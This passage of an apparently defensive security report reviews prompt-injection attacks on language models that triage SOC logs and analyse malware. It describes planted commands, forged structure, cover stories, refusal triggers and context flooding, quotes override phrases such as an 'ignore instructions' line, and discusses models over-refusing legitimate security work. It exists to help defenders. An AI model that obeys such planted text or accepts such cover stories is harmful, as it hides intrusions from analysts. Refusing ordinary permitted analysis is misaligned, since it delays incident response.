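| Direct command | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | LLM01 Prompt Injection |
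| False authority | Impersonation (AML.T0073) | LLM01 Prompt Injection |
| Forged structure | Special Character Sets (AML.T0069.000); False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071) | LLM01 Prompt Injection |
| Cover story | Masquerading (AML.T0074) | LLM07 Misinformation |
| Refusal trigger | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | LLM01 Prompt Injection |
| Flooding or truncation | Spamming AI System with Chaff Data (AML.T0046); Resource-Intensive Queries (AML.T0034.001) | LLM06 Unbounded Consumption |
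| Attack on a parser | Exploitation for Defense Evasion (AML.T0107) | No close match |
| Attack on a display | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | LLM10 Improper Output Handling |

Several matches are loose. The definition of Evade AI Model fits a hidden attack well, but MITRE tags it only for predictive AI (models that classify or score), not generative AI. Special Character Sets covers discovering a system's markers, which an attacker would do before forging them. Denial of AI Service concerns overloaded systems and does not really describe a model that refuses one file. The team should keep its own plain description beside each standard name so that the register preserves these distinctions.

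A register should also identify the version of each catalogue it cites. The OWASP project reordered its list in 2026, so LLM10 now means Improper Output Handling, whereas in the 2025 edition it meant Unbounded Consumption. Dehghantanha's survey uses the older number, so a register should say "LLM10:2026". *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly, so the team should record which release it used and check for a newer one at each review. MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, covers ordinary software attacks in more detail. *Updates* (MITRE ATT&CK, 2026) lists version 20, released on 13 October, as the current one.

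Neither list ranks threats in the order a SOC should address them. The OWASP project based three-quarters of its ranking on a vote of practitioners and the rest on 7,714 recorded incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the incidents alone would have put prompt injection outside the top ten. The project attributes the low ranking to good defences. In security work, a simpler reason may be that the incidents came from public vulnerability databases, and an analyser that wrongly calls an intrusion harmless may leave nothing for anyone to report.

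## How do logs and alerts carry attacks?

Many attacks write text to a log as a side effect. A scan for weaknesses leaves the addresses it requests and the browser names it supplies (the "user agent" field), and password guessing leaves the usernames it tries. An SQL injection attempt puts its commands in the address or in the body of the request, which carries form data. An intruder who smuggles data out through DNS, the system that looks up domain names, puts a piece of that data in each name the infected computer looks up.

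An attacker can put hostile text into any of these fields without extra effort. An attacker who plants text on a web page must wait for the right person to open it, whereas the SOC collects its logs automatically, including records of requests that a firewall blocked.

### Summaries with a false source address

In September 2025, *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, from LevelBlue's SpiderLabs research team, showed how simple such an attack can be. A consultant gave three log records to three models, each of which had a short standing instruction to help analysts by summarising logs.

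The first record was a web request with an instruction in the browser name telling the model to replace the request's source address with another one and not to mention the change. The summary gave the false address. The instruction also worked when it was in the requested web address, which an attacker can type into an ordinary browser. The second record was a failed login over SSH, a service for controlling computers remotely. A similar instruction in the username again led the model to give a false address in its summary.

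The third was a failed Windows login, logged as event 4625. This time the instruction also changed the computer's name, so that the attempt seemed to come from a payroll workstation. The model repeated both false details and advised the analyst to check the false address for malicious activity. A SOC that took the advice would investigate a healthy computer while the attack continued elsewhere.

Windows recorded all 120 characters that the consultant typed into the username and another 120 in the domain. The consultant had expected to run out of space, because the documentation gave a limit of 20 characters for a username. The consultant did not look for the upper limit.

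LevelBlue held back the third test while it dealt with the vendor, which its *Scenario 3* identified in 2026 as Microsoft. Microsoft's security response centre had decided that the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. The decision is defensible because Windows recorded the login accurately, and shortening the field would leave the same weakness in every other log. A SOC should therefore not wait for a patch.

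LevelBlue withheld the models' names and published single responses, so its tests show that the attack can work but not how often. They also suggest a simple control. The true source address was in its own field, so ordinary software could have copied it into the summary without letting the model rewrite it.

Intruders can also hide instructions to the model in the commands they run after breaking in. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima (2026) describes a test in which the security company Sygnia hid text in the comments of a PowerShell command. PowerShell, a command language for Windows, ignores comments, so an attacker can write anything there without affecting the attack. The command downloaded Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, and the comments asked for a summary that left it out. Nakajima reports that the test succeeded but gives no success rate.

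### Pandey and Bhujang's 48 conditions

Pandey and Bhujang measured attack success rates in May 2026. Their attacker can send traffic to a company's public services but has no account and cannot access the internal network or alter stored logs. The attacker knows that a language model will read the logs but does not know the wording of its prompt.

For each condition, the researchers generated 200 log records from templates. Of these, 120 described attacks such as SQL injection, password guessing and DNS tunnelling, and 80 described ordinary traffic. They added hostile text to one randomly chosen field in each malicious record, then gave the records to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

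The tests used four classes of hostile text: direct commands, false authority (a note from a supposed SOC administrator or team lead), forged structure (a fake end to the log data, followed by a finished verdict) and disguised commands (readable text with a prefix that made it look encoded).

The model labelled each event, summarised it and recommended a response. An attack on the label succeeded if the model called a malicious event benign. An attack on the summary succeeded if the model accepted the planted instruction, left out the malicious event or reached a benign conclusion that the log contradicted. An attack on the recommendation succeeded if the model advised no action or discouraged escalation.

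There were also four levels of defence. The first had no defence. The second wrapped each field in tags and told the model that field values were untrusted data. The third added a filter that removed suspicious keywords. The fourth kept the tags but replaced the filter with a fixed output format, such as one of three labels or one of three prewritten sentences.

The table gives the success rates for the two strongest classes of text. The last row averages all four classes over all three tasks.

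| Task and hostile text | No defence | Tagged fields | Tags and keyword filter | Tags and fixed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Labels, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summaries, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summaries, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendations, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
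| Recommendations, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average of all classes and tasks | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Direct commands never changed a label, with or without defences, and succeeded at most 15% of the time against summaries. Disguised commands always failed. These failures show that the model could recognise the attacks in the records, so the forged note was probably responsible when the model called 68% of them benign.

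Tagging the fields cut the success rate of false authority attacks from 68% to 15%, but adding a fixed output format to the tags raised it to 33%. The margin of error is about 7 to 9 percentage points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Pandey and Bhujang note that a fixed format acts only after the model has read the forged note, and suggest that having fewer possible answers makes the model choose "benign" more often. They did not test this explanation, and other work, including Nakajima's, found fixed formats much more protective.

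Summaries did worst. With no defence, attacks using forged structure succeeded 96% of the time, yet there were no explicit "benign" verdicts. Instead, the model left out the malicious activity, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act, and a simple check would miss these failures. Writing a summary involves more choices than assigning a label, such as which evidence matters, what to leave out and how strongly to word the rest, and the forged ending seems to have affected those choices.

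The count of zero may be unreliable, because the paper's own example of a successful attack describes the log entry as benign. Even so, software that searches summaries for the word "benign" would miss a summary that describes an SQL injection attempt as routine traffic. A better test checks for each fact that a correct summary must contain, such as the type of attack, its source and its target.

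The 11.8% average under the last defence also understates the risk, because half the classes in it rarely work and an attacker can avoid them. If we count only the most successful class for each task, the average success rate is 68% without defences, 26% with the keyword filter and 30% with fixed output. On that measure, both defences still prevent more than half of the successes, but fixed output is no longer the better of the two.

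The study is limited because it used synthetic logs and one old, small model. It also provides evidence against applying one model's results to another. A simulated analyst, built for the study from earlier literature, predicted that direct commands would change 92% of undefended labels, but the real figure was zero. A team that relies on published rates for an older model could similarly overestimate or underestimate the risk to its own.

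### More records and other models

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contained hostile text. The attacks were meant to conceal activity, create false alarms, leak information or take over the output. They succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and up to 88.2%. That average is far above Pandey and Bhujang's undefended average, but the two measure different things because the attacks had different goals and theirs includes two classes that nearly always failed.

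The more useful finding for a threat model is that attacks split across several log entries succeeded 76.4% of the time. Each entry looks harmless on its own, so a filter that checks one entry at a time can miss the attack, but the model reads them together. A team should therefore run its detector on the assembled prompt as well as on each field.

*LogJack* (2026), which mainly studied logs that lead agents to run commands, found that detectors caught hostile text when it stood alone but missed the same text inside log records. The paper attributes this to the timestamps, service names and error messages, which make the text look like normal operational material. A team that tests a detector on bare phrases may therefore overrate it.

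Karanjai and colleagues combined input filtering, a stricter prompt and checks on the output. Together these cut successful attacks by 90.4% and left a success rate of 8.4%. An attacker can easily retry, but each failed attempt leaves another record that the SOC might notice.

A hostile record reaches the model only if the search that gathers the evidence retrieves it. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested this in 2,250 runs with five small open models. Its summariser searched a store of logs and put the most relevant excerpts into the prompt, without warning the model that they might contain instructions. The hostile text was in the browser name and was meant to make the summary direct analysts to an email address that the attacker controlled.

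Overall, the attack succeeded in 16.1% of runs, but that average covers very different conditions.

| Logs in the store | One hostile record | One hostile record disguised as a security event | Repeated hostile records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 55.6% | 13.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% (never retrieved) | 14.0% |
| 100 | 0% (never retrieved) | 0% | 1.2% |

In two of the four conditions with no successes, the search never retrieved the hostile record, so those results are not evidence that the models resisted it. In the other two, the models received the hostile text every time and did not follow it. A team testing such a system should record both how often the text reached the prompt and how often it worked once there.

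The ten-log results are the most relevant to triage because an investigation usually narrows the evidence to a few suspicious records. Small companies and quiet nights can also produce small batches. The zeros in larger batches are weaker evidence. The search retrieved the disguised record every time from 100 logs but never from 50, which suggests that the outcome depended on small details of the chosen logs and that a different set of 50 could easily give a different result.

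The attack's success rate also varied widely between models, averaging 26.4% against Qwen 2.5 7B and 2.4% against Phi-3 Mini over the nine conditions. The Emerging Evaluations Project warns against choosing a model on this rate alone, since a model may ignore hostile instructions partly because it is poor at following any instructions.

### Cover stories against a current model

All five of those models are small and fairly old. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite in November 2026. The models decided which alerts to close and which to send to an analyst in a simulated company with 200 employees and 35 log sources, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems.

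Canale first measured how the models handled alerts with no hostile text. Of 59 alerts that showed evidence of an attack, flash-lite closed 31 and Gemini 4 closed 21. Some attacks had other alerts that stayed open, but flash-lite closed every alert for 17 of the 39 detected attacks, and Gemini 4 did so for 12, which removed those attacks from the analysts' queue. Without such a baseline, a team could blame injection for mistakes that the model makes anyway, and buy an injection detector when it needs a better model or better evidence.

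Fixed phrases that looked like instructions caused flash-lite to close only one case and Gemini 4 to close none, which fits Pandey and Bhujang's result for direct commands.

Canale then used another language model as the attacker. It wrote text for fields that a real attacker could control, such as a command line, a browser name or the stated reason for requesting access. After each attempt it received only the verdict and could try again. Canale excluded the cases that the models had already closed without any injected text, leaving 27 for flash-lite and 24 for Gemini 4.

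The attacker got flash-lite to close 22% of these cases on the first attempt and 56% within eight. It got Gemini 4 to close 17% on the first attempt, and the figure was still 17% after four. The successful texts were cover stories, such as an approved emergency repair or a routine health check. Telling the model to treat every field as data did not help, because the cover stories contained no instructions and the model treated them as data but accepted them as true.

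Real attackers rarely see an analyser's verdict, though they may guess it from how long their access lasts, so the 56% figure probably overstates their success. The first-attempt figures are more realistic because they don't depend on feedback, but 17% of 24 cases is only four alerts. Canale's results are better evidence for testing cover stories early than for any exact success rate.

A rule outside the model let it close an alert only if it stated at least 90% confidence and a separately calculated risk score was below 0.9. This rule cut the attacker's success rate to 30% against flash-lite and 8% against Gemini 4.

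Canale also tested a complete system that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and linked evidence from several logs. The attacker tried to hide seven attacks from this system and failed each time. In two cases Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert, but the same attack had raised another alert that the attacker could not influence. Seven cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but the result makes sense because a cover story in a command line cannot change what a different system recorded. A team can use its inventory to check whether a "benign" verdict relies on at least one field that the attacker did not write.

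### What survives in a real pipeline

Tests on simulated logs don't show how much hostile text gets through the parsers and length limits of a working SIEM. Seymour, who works at Salesforce, examined this in a real company's pipeline for a poster at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. The poster's abstract describes four effects of hostile text: missed detections, decoy investigations, analyses that never finish and tool calls that the attacker directs. According to the abstract, the study separates realistic effects from theoretical ones, but the abstract doesn't list the fields whose hostile text gets through or give success rates. Because parsers and settings differ between companies, such a list would be of limited use elsewhere, and a SOC would still need to send marker strings through its own system.

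*The Weight of Evidence*, a second poster from the same session (AI Village, *Poster Archive*, 2026), examines the explanations that accompany wrong verdicts. Wilson built a typical triage agent at Microsoft and altered exactly one piece of evidence in each trial. Altering one field under an attacker's control could change the verdict, and the agent's reasoning still seemed sound. An analyst who checks only whether the explanation makes sense would probably approve the wrong verdict.

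Wilson recommends looking for wrongly closed alerts before looking for unnecessary escalations, because a person reads an escalated alert and may notice the hostile text, while usually nobody looks at a closed one. A team can find some of the wrongly closed alerts by having an analyst review a random sample of closed alerts each week. The analyst reads the raw log first and reads the model's explanation only after reaching a verdict.

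## What have attackers already put in malware for AI tools to read?

Attackers have been putting text in malware for AI tools to read since at least January 2025, whereas the log attacks in the previous section were all researchers' tests.

Many analysis tools extract the readable text from a suspicious file and give it to a model, which labels the file or explains what a function does. Malware authors have long tried to defeat analysis by encrypting their programs or checking whether a debugger is running. Some now also add text aimed at the model, which usually has no effect when the program runs. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) of Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, traces this practice through 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026.

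### Reassurances and commands

The earliest of the four families, FRUITSHELL, is a PowerShell script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its author put a two-line comment at the top, using the first line to tell AI models that they need not analyse the file and the second to claim that the script generates prime numbers. It contains no code for this. The false claim is a cover story, the kind of text that worked best against Gemini 4 in Canale's tests.

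Over the next 15 months, Talos found the identical comment in nine other scripts from at least four actors. None was a variant of FRUITSHELL, and at least one belonged to a much more advanced collection. The copying shows that the comment is easy to reuse, but not that it works. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes malware writing as conservative and often reliant on decade-old code, so some of these actors may never have tested the comment.

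Check Point described a malware prototype named Skynet, which an anonymous user uploaded in June 2025 to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files with many antivirus engines. The program seemed half finished, and it printed the data it collected instead of sending it out. It contained a command for any language model analysing it to ignore its instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it had found no malware. Check Point gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued the analysis. According to TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way to tell AI-based detection*, Check Point's analysis system also flagged the text as an attempted prompt injection.

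Koi Security's scanner flagged a package on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code, because of a similar text. The package posed as an add-on for a popular code-checking tool and contained an unused string with an instruction for the model to forget everything and a claim that the code was legitimate. The discovery came late. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the package had been in the registry since February 2024, had 18,988 downloads and was still available in December 2025. Koi found the string in version 1.2.1, so it may have been added after the package was first published.

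### Forged error messages

Later malware authors put more work into the text. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), by the security company SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, describes a Mac program that steals browser data and stored passwords. SentinelLABS has high confidence that the program belongs to a cluster of Mac malware aligned with North Korea.

The program contains 38 fabricated system messages, set between markers that imitate those an AI analysis tool might put around its data. The messages report an expired token, exhausted memory, a full disk and repeated failures. An agent that treated them as genuine would conclude that its session was failing. SentinelLABS thinks the aim was to make the agent abort, shorten or refuse the analysis. It examined the program's code and does not report that the messages misled any tool.

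Cadieux (2026), in *Making sure the checks get printed*, mentions "template spraying", a technique that Talos has seen aimed at specific models. The name suggests forged structure tailored to each model. Cadieux also notes that MANTLEMAZE, one of the four families, abuses flawed drivers to disable the endpoint sensor. A SOC could therefore lose the sensor's records in the same attack that misleads its model.

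### Text written to be refused

The attackers behind Hades, a campaign that became known in June 2026, tried to exploit a model's safety training. SC Media reports that researchers found 37 malicious files across 19 packages on PyPI, the public registry of Python code. The packages targeted users of bioinformatics software and stole access keys and cloud credentials from developers' computers.

Endor Labs analysed a package with a 5.4 MB JavaScript file. The first 99 lines are a comment containing a fake switch to an "unrestricted" mode for the model, followed by requests for help with biological and nuclear weapons. All the malicious code is on line 101. As Tom's Hardware explains, the attackers wanted the model to refuse rather than comply, so that the scan would stop before line 101.

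ESET's *GuardBreaker* summarises findings by the company StepSecurity that another text in the same campaign instructed the model to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. A model that obeyed this text would help the attackers, but so might a cautious model that refused the first one.

The security company ESET found a refusal trigger in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used a script that installs MATCHBOIL, a program that delivers further malware and that only this group uses. The group had added a comment to the script asking for guidance on building a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and infers that the group expected to meet an AI system. This is plausible because the group's malware also checked for conventional analysis tools in other recent attacks. But ESET does not report that the target used an AI scanner,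 or that any scanner stopped at the comment.

SentinelLABS notes that the leaked code of Shai-Hulud, another malware campaign against software packages, contained a "magic string" meant to stop Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, from analysing it. A filter that looks for dangerous topics, such as weapons, would miss this kind of refusal trigger.

### Text that fills the context window

Socket, a company that scans software packages, reported an npm package that combined prompt injection, safety-triggering comments and flooding. According to ESET, the package's main file repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times before the malicious script began.

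The author apparently hoped to fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The phrase is about five tokens long, so 20,000 copies would take up half of a 200,000-token window but only a tenth of a million-token one. The repeated text might therefore fail against a large model but still work against the small, cheap one that many teams would use for a first check.

### How often does it work?

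No public report identifies a commercial product that passed one of these files as safe because of the text. This is only weak evidence that the products resist it, since a successful attack would probably go unreported.

In Talos's own tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Cadieux's announcement of the survey gives 35% for the techniques in general. Fetterman's wording, which includes "best", comes from the survey itself, so the figure is better read as the result for the best techniques than as an average.

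The 35% figure is also a poor forecast for any particular SOC, because the rate depends heavily on the software around the model, as Pandey and Bhujang's results with tagged log fields show. A much lower rate could still be worth the attacker's trouble, since adding a comment takes almost no effort.

The 84 samples do not measure how common the practice is either, because Talos found them with CAIRN, a toolkit for hunting AI-related malware that searches for text addressed to models (Fetterman, *Introducing CAIRN*, 2026). How often a typical SOC encounters such text is unknown, but GuardBreaker shows that at least one group attacking real targets already uses it.

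### Is the text always detectable?

Fetterman argues that text written for AI tools must always be plaintext and is therefore always detectable, so Cadieux advises teams to flag commands in a program that are addressed to analysis systems. Fetterman's argument is partly right. An attacker can encrypt the malicious code, but the text has to reach the model in a form it can read, and the defender controls the software that delivers it.

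However, the words don't have to be readable in the original file. An analyser may unpack an archive or decode a string before it builds the prompt, and some models can read base64 or text in an image directly. A detector that searches only the raw file could miss all of these. As with logs, it should also search the assembled prompt, and any images need a separate check.

A detector also has to recognise the text as hostile. FRUITSHELL's first line is easy to find because it names its intended readers, but the second looks like an ordinary programmer's comment. If an attacker kept only the second line, a search for commands to AI systems would miss it, and the defender would have to compare the comment with the code to discover that it was false.

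Talos found its 84 samples by searching for this language, so its survey cannot settle the matter. It would have missed malware containing text that the search did not match.

In practice, defenders also have to look for text aimed at AI tools. A month after somebody uploaded macOS.Gaslight to VirusTotal, the static engines there still did not detect it, and Apple's rule recognised only that exact file. A file can therefore carry 38 fake system messages and still pass many ordinary scanners. Those engines look for malware in general, so a search for the fake messages themselves might still have found them.

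False alarms are a smaller problem. Software that uses language models contains many instructions to them, and security tools may include hostile phrases as test data, so a match alone should not decide the verdict.

### Why a refusal or a partial read is not a clean verdict

Denial of analysis works when the surrounding software treats a missing analysis as a clean result. Suppose a program blocks a package only if the model's answer contains the word "malicious". A refusal does not contain that word, so the package gets through. The same happens if the program skips a file whenever the model's service returns an error.

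A partial read is harder to notice because the model returns a normal answer. If the software sends only the first 100 lines of the Hades file, the model receives the decoy comment and none of the malicious code. It might correctly describe those lines as odd but harmless.

Some large files have to be cut to fit in a model's context window. At roughly four bytes per token, a 5.4 MB file comes to more than 1.3 million tokens, which is too many for even a million-token window. The software has to record which text the model received, because the model's output cannot show what was left out.

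The simplest safeguard is to store the state of the analysis separately from the verdict, and to allow "benign" only when the analysis is complete.

| What happened | How ordinary software can tell | State to record |
|---|---|---|
| The model declined | The service returns a refusal, or the answer has no valid label | Refused |
| The software cut the file | It sent fewer bytes than the file contains | Partial, with the parts it sent |
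| The model stopped early | The answer reached its length limit or lacks a required field | Incomplete |
| The parser failed | It returned an error or no text | Unreadable |

A file in any of these states needs another form of analysis. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) points out that conventional methods still work on the Hades file, including searching for known patterns, measuring randomness to find encrypted data, and observing what the program does when it runs. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* adds that models are good at flagging a line of code that decodes and runs a huge block of text, even if they cannot decode the block. A second attempt may therefore be enough if it skips the opening comment and sends the model that line.

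If the model refuses to analyse a script, the software can use a parser to remove the comments and submit the script again. If the model then analyses the stripped copy, the comments probably caused the refusal, which is a good reason to treat the file as hostile. This would help with FRUITSHELL, Hades and GuardBreaker, which all put the text in comments, but not with Skynet, macOS.Gaslight or the package Koi found, where the text is part of the program's data. The team should always keep the original, because the hostile text is evidence.

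A company can hold a new software package until somebody has checked it, though this makes a developer wait. If the file is already running on an employee's laptop, waiting helps the intruder, so the SOC may need to isolate the laptop based on the other evidence before anyone finishes analysing the file. ESET warns that attackers could gain time by steering agents towards steps that need human review.

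### When models refuse legitimate work

Models also refuse security work when no attacker has planted anything. Malware, stolen passwords and attack commands are a SOC's normal material, and they resemble what a model's safety training teaches it to avoid. Cisco Talos calls the effect of these refusals a "safety penalty". Its main example is a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's primary cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response.

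One incident does not show how often this happens, and the rate probably varies a good deal between models and tasks. Talos advises teams to measure their own refusal rates. *Sorry, I can’t help with that* (Bianco, 2026) reports on a Talos evaluation of 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings. Higher settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked responses, so a team cannot assume that paying for more reasoning will reduce refusals.

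Ordinary refusals also make planted ones harder to notice. If an analyser declines one malware file in 20 for no good reason, analysts will get used to clearing refusals quickly, and a refusal caused by a GuardBreaker comment will look like any other. The team should record the refusal rate for each kind of file before launch so that it can notice a change, and should have someone check what the model was reading when it declined.

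Bianco wants security teams to control the limits on their models and be able to lift a safeguard temporarily. Talos suggests a fallback that sends refused prompts to a local model without such restrictions. The fallback would have helped in a case like Hugging Face's, but it also lets an attacker who can trigger a refusal choose which model reads the file, and the local model may be smaller and easier to mislead. The team should test the fallback against the same hostile files as the main model, give it no additional permissions, and keep the original refusal on the case record even if the second model classifies the file as clean.

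## How easily can a malicious file mislead the model that analyses it?

The samples that Fetterman traced show what malware authors have tried, but not how well a carefully written lie could work. In 2026, several groups measured this by planting misleading text in programs they already understood and comparing the model's answers with and without it. Attack success rates ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the model, the evidence it received and what the surrounding software did with its answer.

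### What the model sees of a program

A script such as FRUITSHELL is ordinary text, so a model can read all of it, including the comments. Most Windows programs are compiled, which means a compiler has translated the source code into machine instructions and dropped the comments. These files are usually too large to give to a model as raw bytes, so software extracts selected evidence and puts that in the prompt. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALIBI* that this step is necessary at scale but leaves the malware's author in control of part of what the model reads.

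The last column below assumes that the author wants the program to keep working exactly as before.

| Evidence | What it contains | What the author can change |
|---|---|---|
| Strings | Readable text stored in the file, such as web addresses and error messages | Can add any text, even if the program never uses it |
| Metadata | Product name, version, build date and the names of the file's sections | Nearly everything |
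| Digital signature | Cryptographic proof of who published the file | Cannot forge a valid one, but might steal the means to make one |
| Imported functions | Operating-system functions the program calls, for example to read the clipboard | Can easily add unused ones; hiding the ones it needs takes more work |
| Decompiled code | A reconstruction of the source code from the machine instructions | Can add text and unused code around the working parts |
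| Sandbox record | What the program did when it ran on an isolated computer | Very little, unless the program detects the sandbox and stays quiet |

Decompiled code seems the most trustworthy static evidence (evidence gathered without running the program) because it is derived from the program's instructions, but it is hard to read. *Decaf* (2026) gives an example in which Ghidra, a free decompiler, reconstructs a function correctly but without its original function names, variable names or comments. The strings, which the attacker chose, may be the only ordinary words in such output. Some newer decompilers use a language model to fill in sensible names. Their output is easier to read, but it can be wrong, so an analyser that reads it is partly relying on another model's guesses.

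### A cover story with no commands in it

Choi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro evidence extracted from 50 malicious Windows programs in MalwareBazaar, a public malware collection. The model could answer benign, suspicious, malicious or unknown. Before any attempt to mislead it, the model called 35 of the programs malicious and missed the other 15.

The researchers then added a small block of text to each file, in a part that the program never executes. The text falsely presented the program as a legitimate security tool and gave harmless reasons for its behaviour. All the suspicious evidence stayed visible. The program's code did not change, so it should behave as before, although the researchers did not run the altered files to check.

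When the researchers planted a story in the files that explained the evidence as harmless, Gemini changed 30 of its 35 malicious verdicts to benign. It changed none when they planted direct commands instead. A weaker story, which called the file harmless without explaining the evidence, still changed 14 verdicts to benign.

The pattern matches Canale's tests on alerts, where the models also resisted commands but accepted some cover stories.

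Choi and colleagues gave the altered files to two other models and repeated the test with 40 malicious Linux programs.

| Model | Windows, called benign | Windows, any verdict below malicious | Linux, called benign | Linux, any verdict below malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

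The zero success rates are encouraging, but 35 files are too few to rule out a true rate of up to about 8%. The lower verdicts also matter, because a SOC that starts with the files rated malicious would open these files later.

However, the figures of 25 and 15 probably overstate the story's effect on GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The 35 files are the ones that Gemini called malicious at the start, and the other models may have rated some of them lower even without the story. GPT-5.5 Pro, for instance, called nine files in the study suspicious both with and without it.

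The story also lowered the models' stated confidence in some verdicts that it didn't change. Where GPT-5.5 Pro kept its malicious label, its confidence fell by about 7 points out of 100, and Claude's fell by about 2. A team that monitors only labels would miss this drop, which could matter if a rule queues files by the model's confidence.

Choi and colleagues attribute the weaker Linux results to a poor fit between the story and the malware. Many of the Linux samples resembled software for taking over routers and other small devices, which a story about a security product doesn't explain well. This is plausible, but the two sets of files also differ in other ways. A story that fails on one kind of malware may work on another, so a team's own test files should resemble what its SOC receives.

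The change to the files also caused Windows Defender, a conventional scanner, to miss 10 of the 39 programs it had detected among the 50 originals. The added material disturbed the file features that Defender matches, even though Defender doesn't interpret the story. A SOC that treats its antivirus and its language model as two separate safeguards should check whether one change to a file can defeat both.

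### What a warning in the prompt achieves

Choi and colleagues also tried a defence. They told Gemini that an attacker controls the strings, section names and metadata in a file, and that Gemini should verify any description of the file that the file itself contains. The prompt did not mention cover stories, so it was not tailored to their own attack.

In a fresh run without the warning, Gemini called 29 of the 35 known malicious files benign. With the warning, it called 15 (42.9%) benign, and no file moved into the benign category. A warning is easy to add and clearly worth including, but a SOC could not rely on it alone when so many malicious files still pass.

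The warning's effect on harmless files is also unknown, because every file in the study was malicious. A model that discounts a file's description of itself might raise more false alarms on real security tools, which legitimately describe themselves that way. A team should test the prompt on harmless software before adopting the prompt.

Claude's explanations suggest ways to verify a program's claims about itself. When it kept a malicious verdict, Claude noted that legitimate products rarely contain text justifying themselves to reverse engineers (people who work out what a compiled program does). It also compared the program's imported functions with those the named product would need.

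Ordinary software can do some of this checking more reliably than the model can. If a file lists a well-known company as its publisher, the software can check the digital signature and label the claim for the model as verified, unverified or contradicted. Choi and colleagues recommend this design but did not build it.

### How one string becomes three witnesses

A true record can mislead a model if the software gives it the wrong role. In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro describes three ways this happens:

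- **Data taken as authority.** A string in the file says to skip the network checks, and the agent skips them as if an analyst had asked.
- **Repeated data taken as corroboration.** Several tools report the same string, and the software treats each report as separate evidence.
- **Stored guesses taken as fact.** An early note suggests that a file belongs to a certain malware family, and a later report calls this confirmed.

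Only the first resembles an ordinary prompt injection. The other two need no command, and the tools may have extracted everything correctly.

Santos-Grueiro built RARE-Bench, a set of harmless Linux programs, to measure these failures. Each program has a clean version and a version with misleading content. Both pass the same behaviour checks, so if the model's answer changes, the program's behaviour is not the reason. The main tests used GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

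The second failure is the most instructive because adding tools can cause it, even though doing so seems prudent. Suppose a program contains a string that refers to password theft but no code for stealing passwords.

1. Three analysis tools (Ghidra, r2pipe and angr) examine the file. Each correctly reports the string in its own format.
2. The software combines the three reports in one prompt. The model drafts a finding that the program steals passwords and cites all three records.
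3. A rule checks whether the finding has enough support. Each record passes on its own, so the rule counts three and marks the finding "validated".

The analyst then reads that three tools confirmed the finding. In fact, the attacker wrote one string and the tools read it three times.

Santos-Grueiro's control changes only the counting. Each record has an identifier, and a table outside the model's reach links that identifier to the place in the file the record came from. Before counting, the software groups records that share a source. The three records then count as one, which is below the threshold, so the software marks the finding "insufficient".

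The test covered 32 cases, pairing 16 programs with each of two models. Counting the records separately validated the false finding in all 32 cases, while counting them by source validated it in none. Both methods kept all 32 properly supported findings. The researcher applied both methods to the same drafts and citations, so chance variation in the models' answers can't explain the difference.

Grouping records only by exact location would close just half of this gap. In the other half of the cases, the tools gave different locations to records that all derived from one source, and all 16 of those false findings remained validated. To catch them, the software also had to follow a record of how each piece of evidence was derived.

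Keeping several tools and correcting how citations are counted makes more sense than relying on a single tool. When the models received output from only one tool, none of the 48 drafts contained enough citations to validate the false finding. But the single tools also supported fewer true findings: 16 of 16 with Ghidra, 9 of 16 with r2pipe and 5 of 16 with angr.

The correction is limited because the software can group only the dependencies it has recorded, and it does not prove that the remaining records are independent. An attacker who controls the whole file could plant two unrelated strings that point to the same false conclusion, and the software might count them as two sources. The software should therefore also require the kind of evidence that fits the claim. A string can show that the file contains certain words, but a claim that the program steals passwords should require working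 code that does so, or a record of it happening.

Nor does the grouping correct ordinary mistakes. Even with the clean programs, both methods validated a false finding in 6 of 32 cases.

The study also found a flaw in its own design. The model's report included a free-text summary, which in all 32 cases repeated the false claim even though the control had rejected it. Santos-Grueiro fixed this by generating the final report only from findings that had passed the check. A SOC that adds a similar control should look for the same flaw, because an analyst is more likely to read the summary than the list of validated findings.

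### The other two failures

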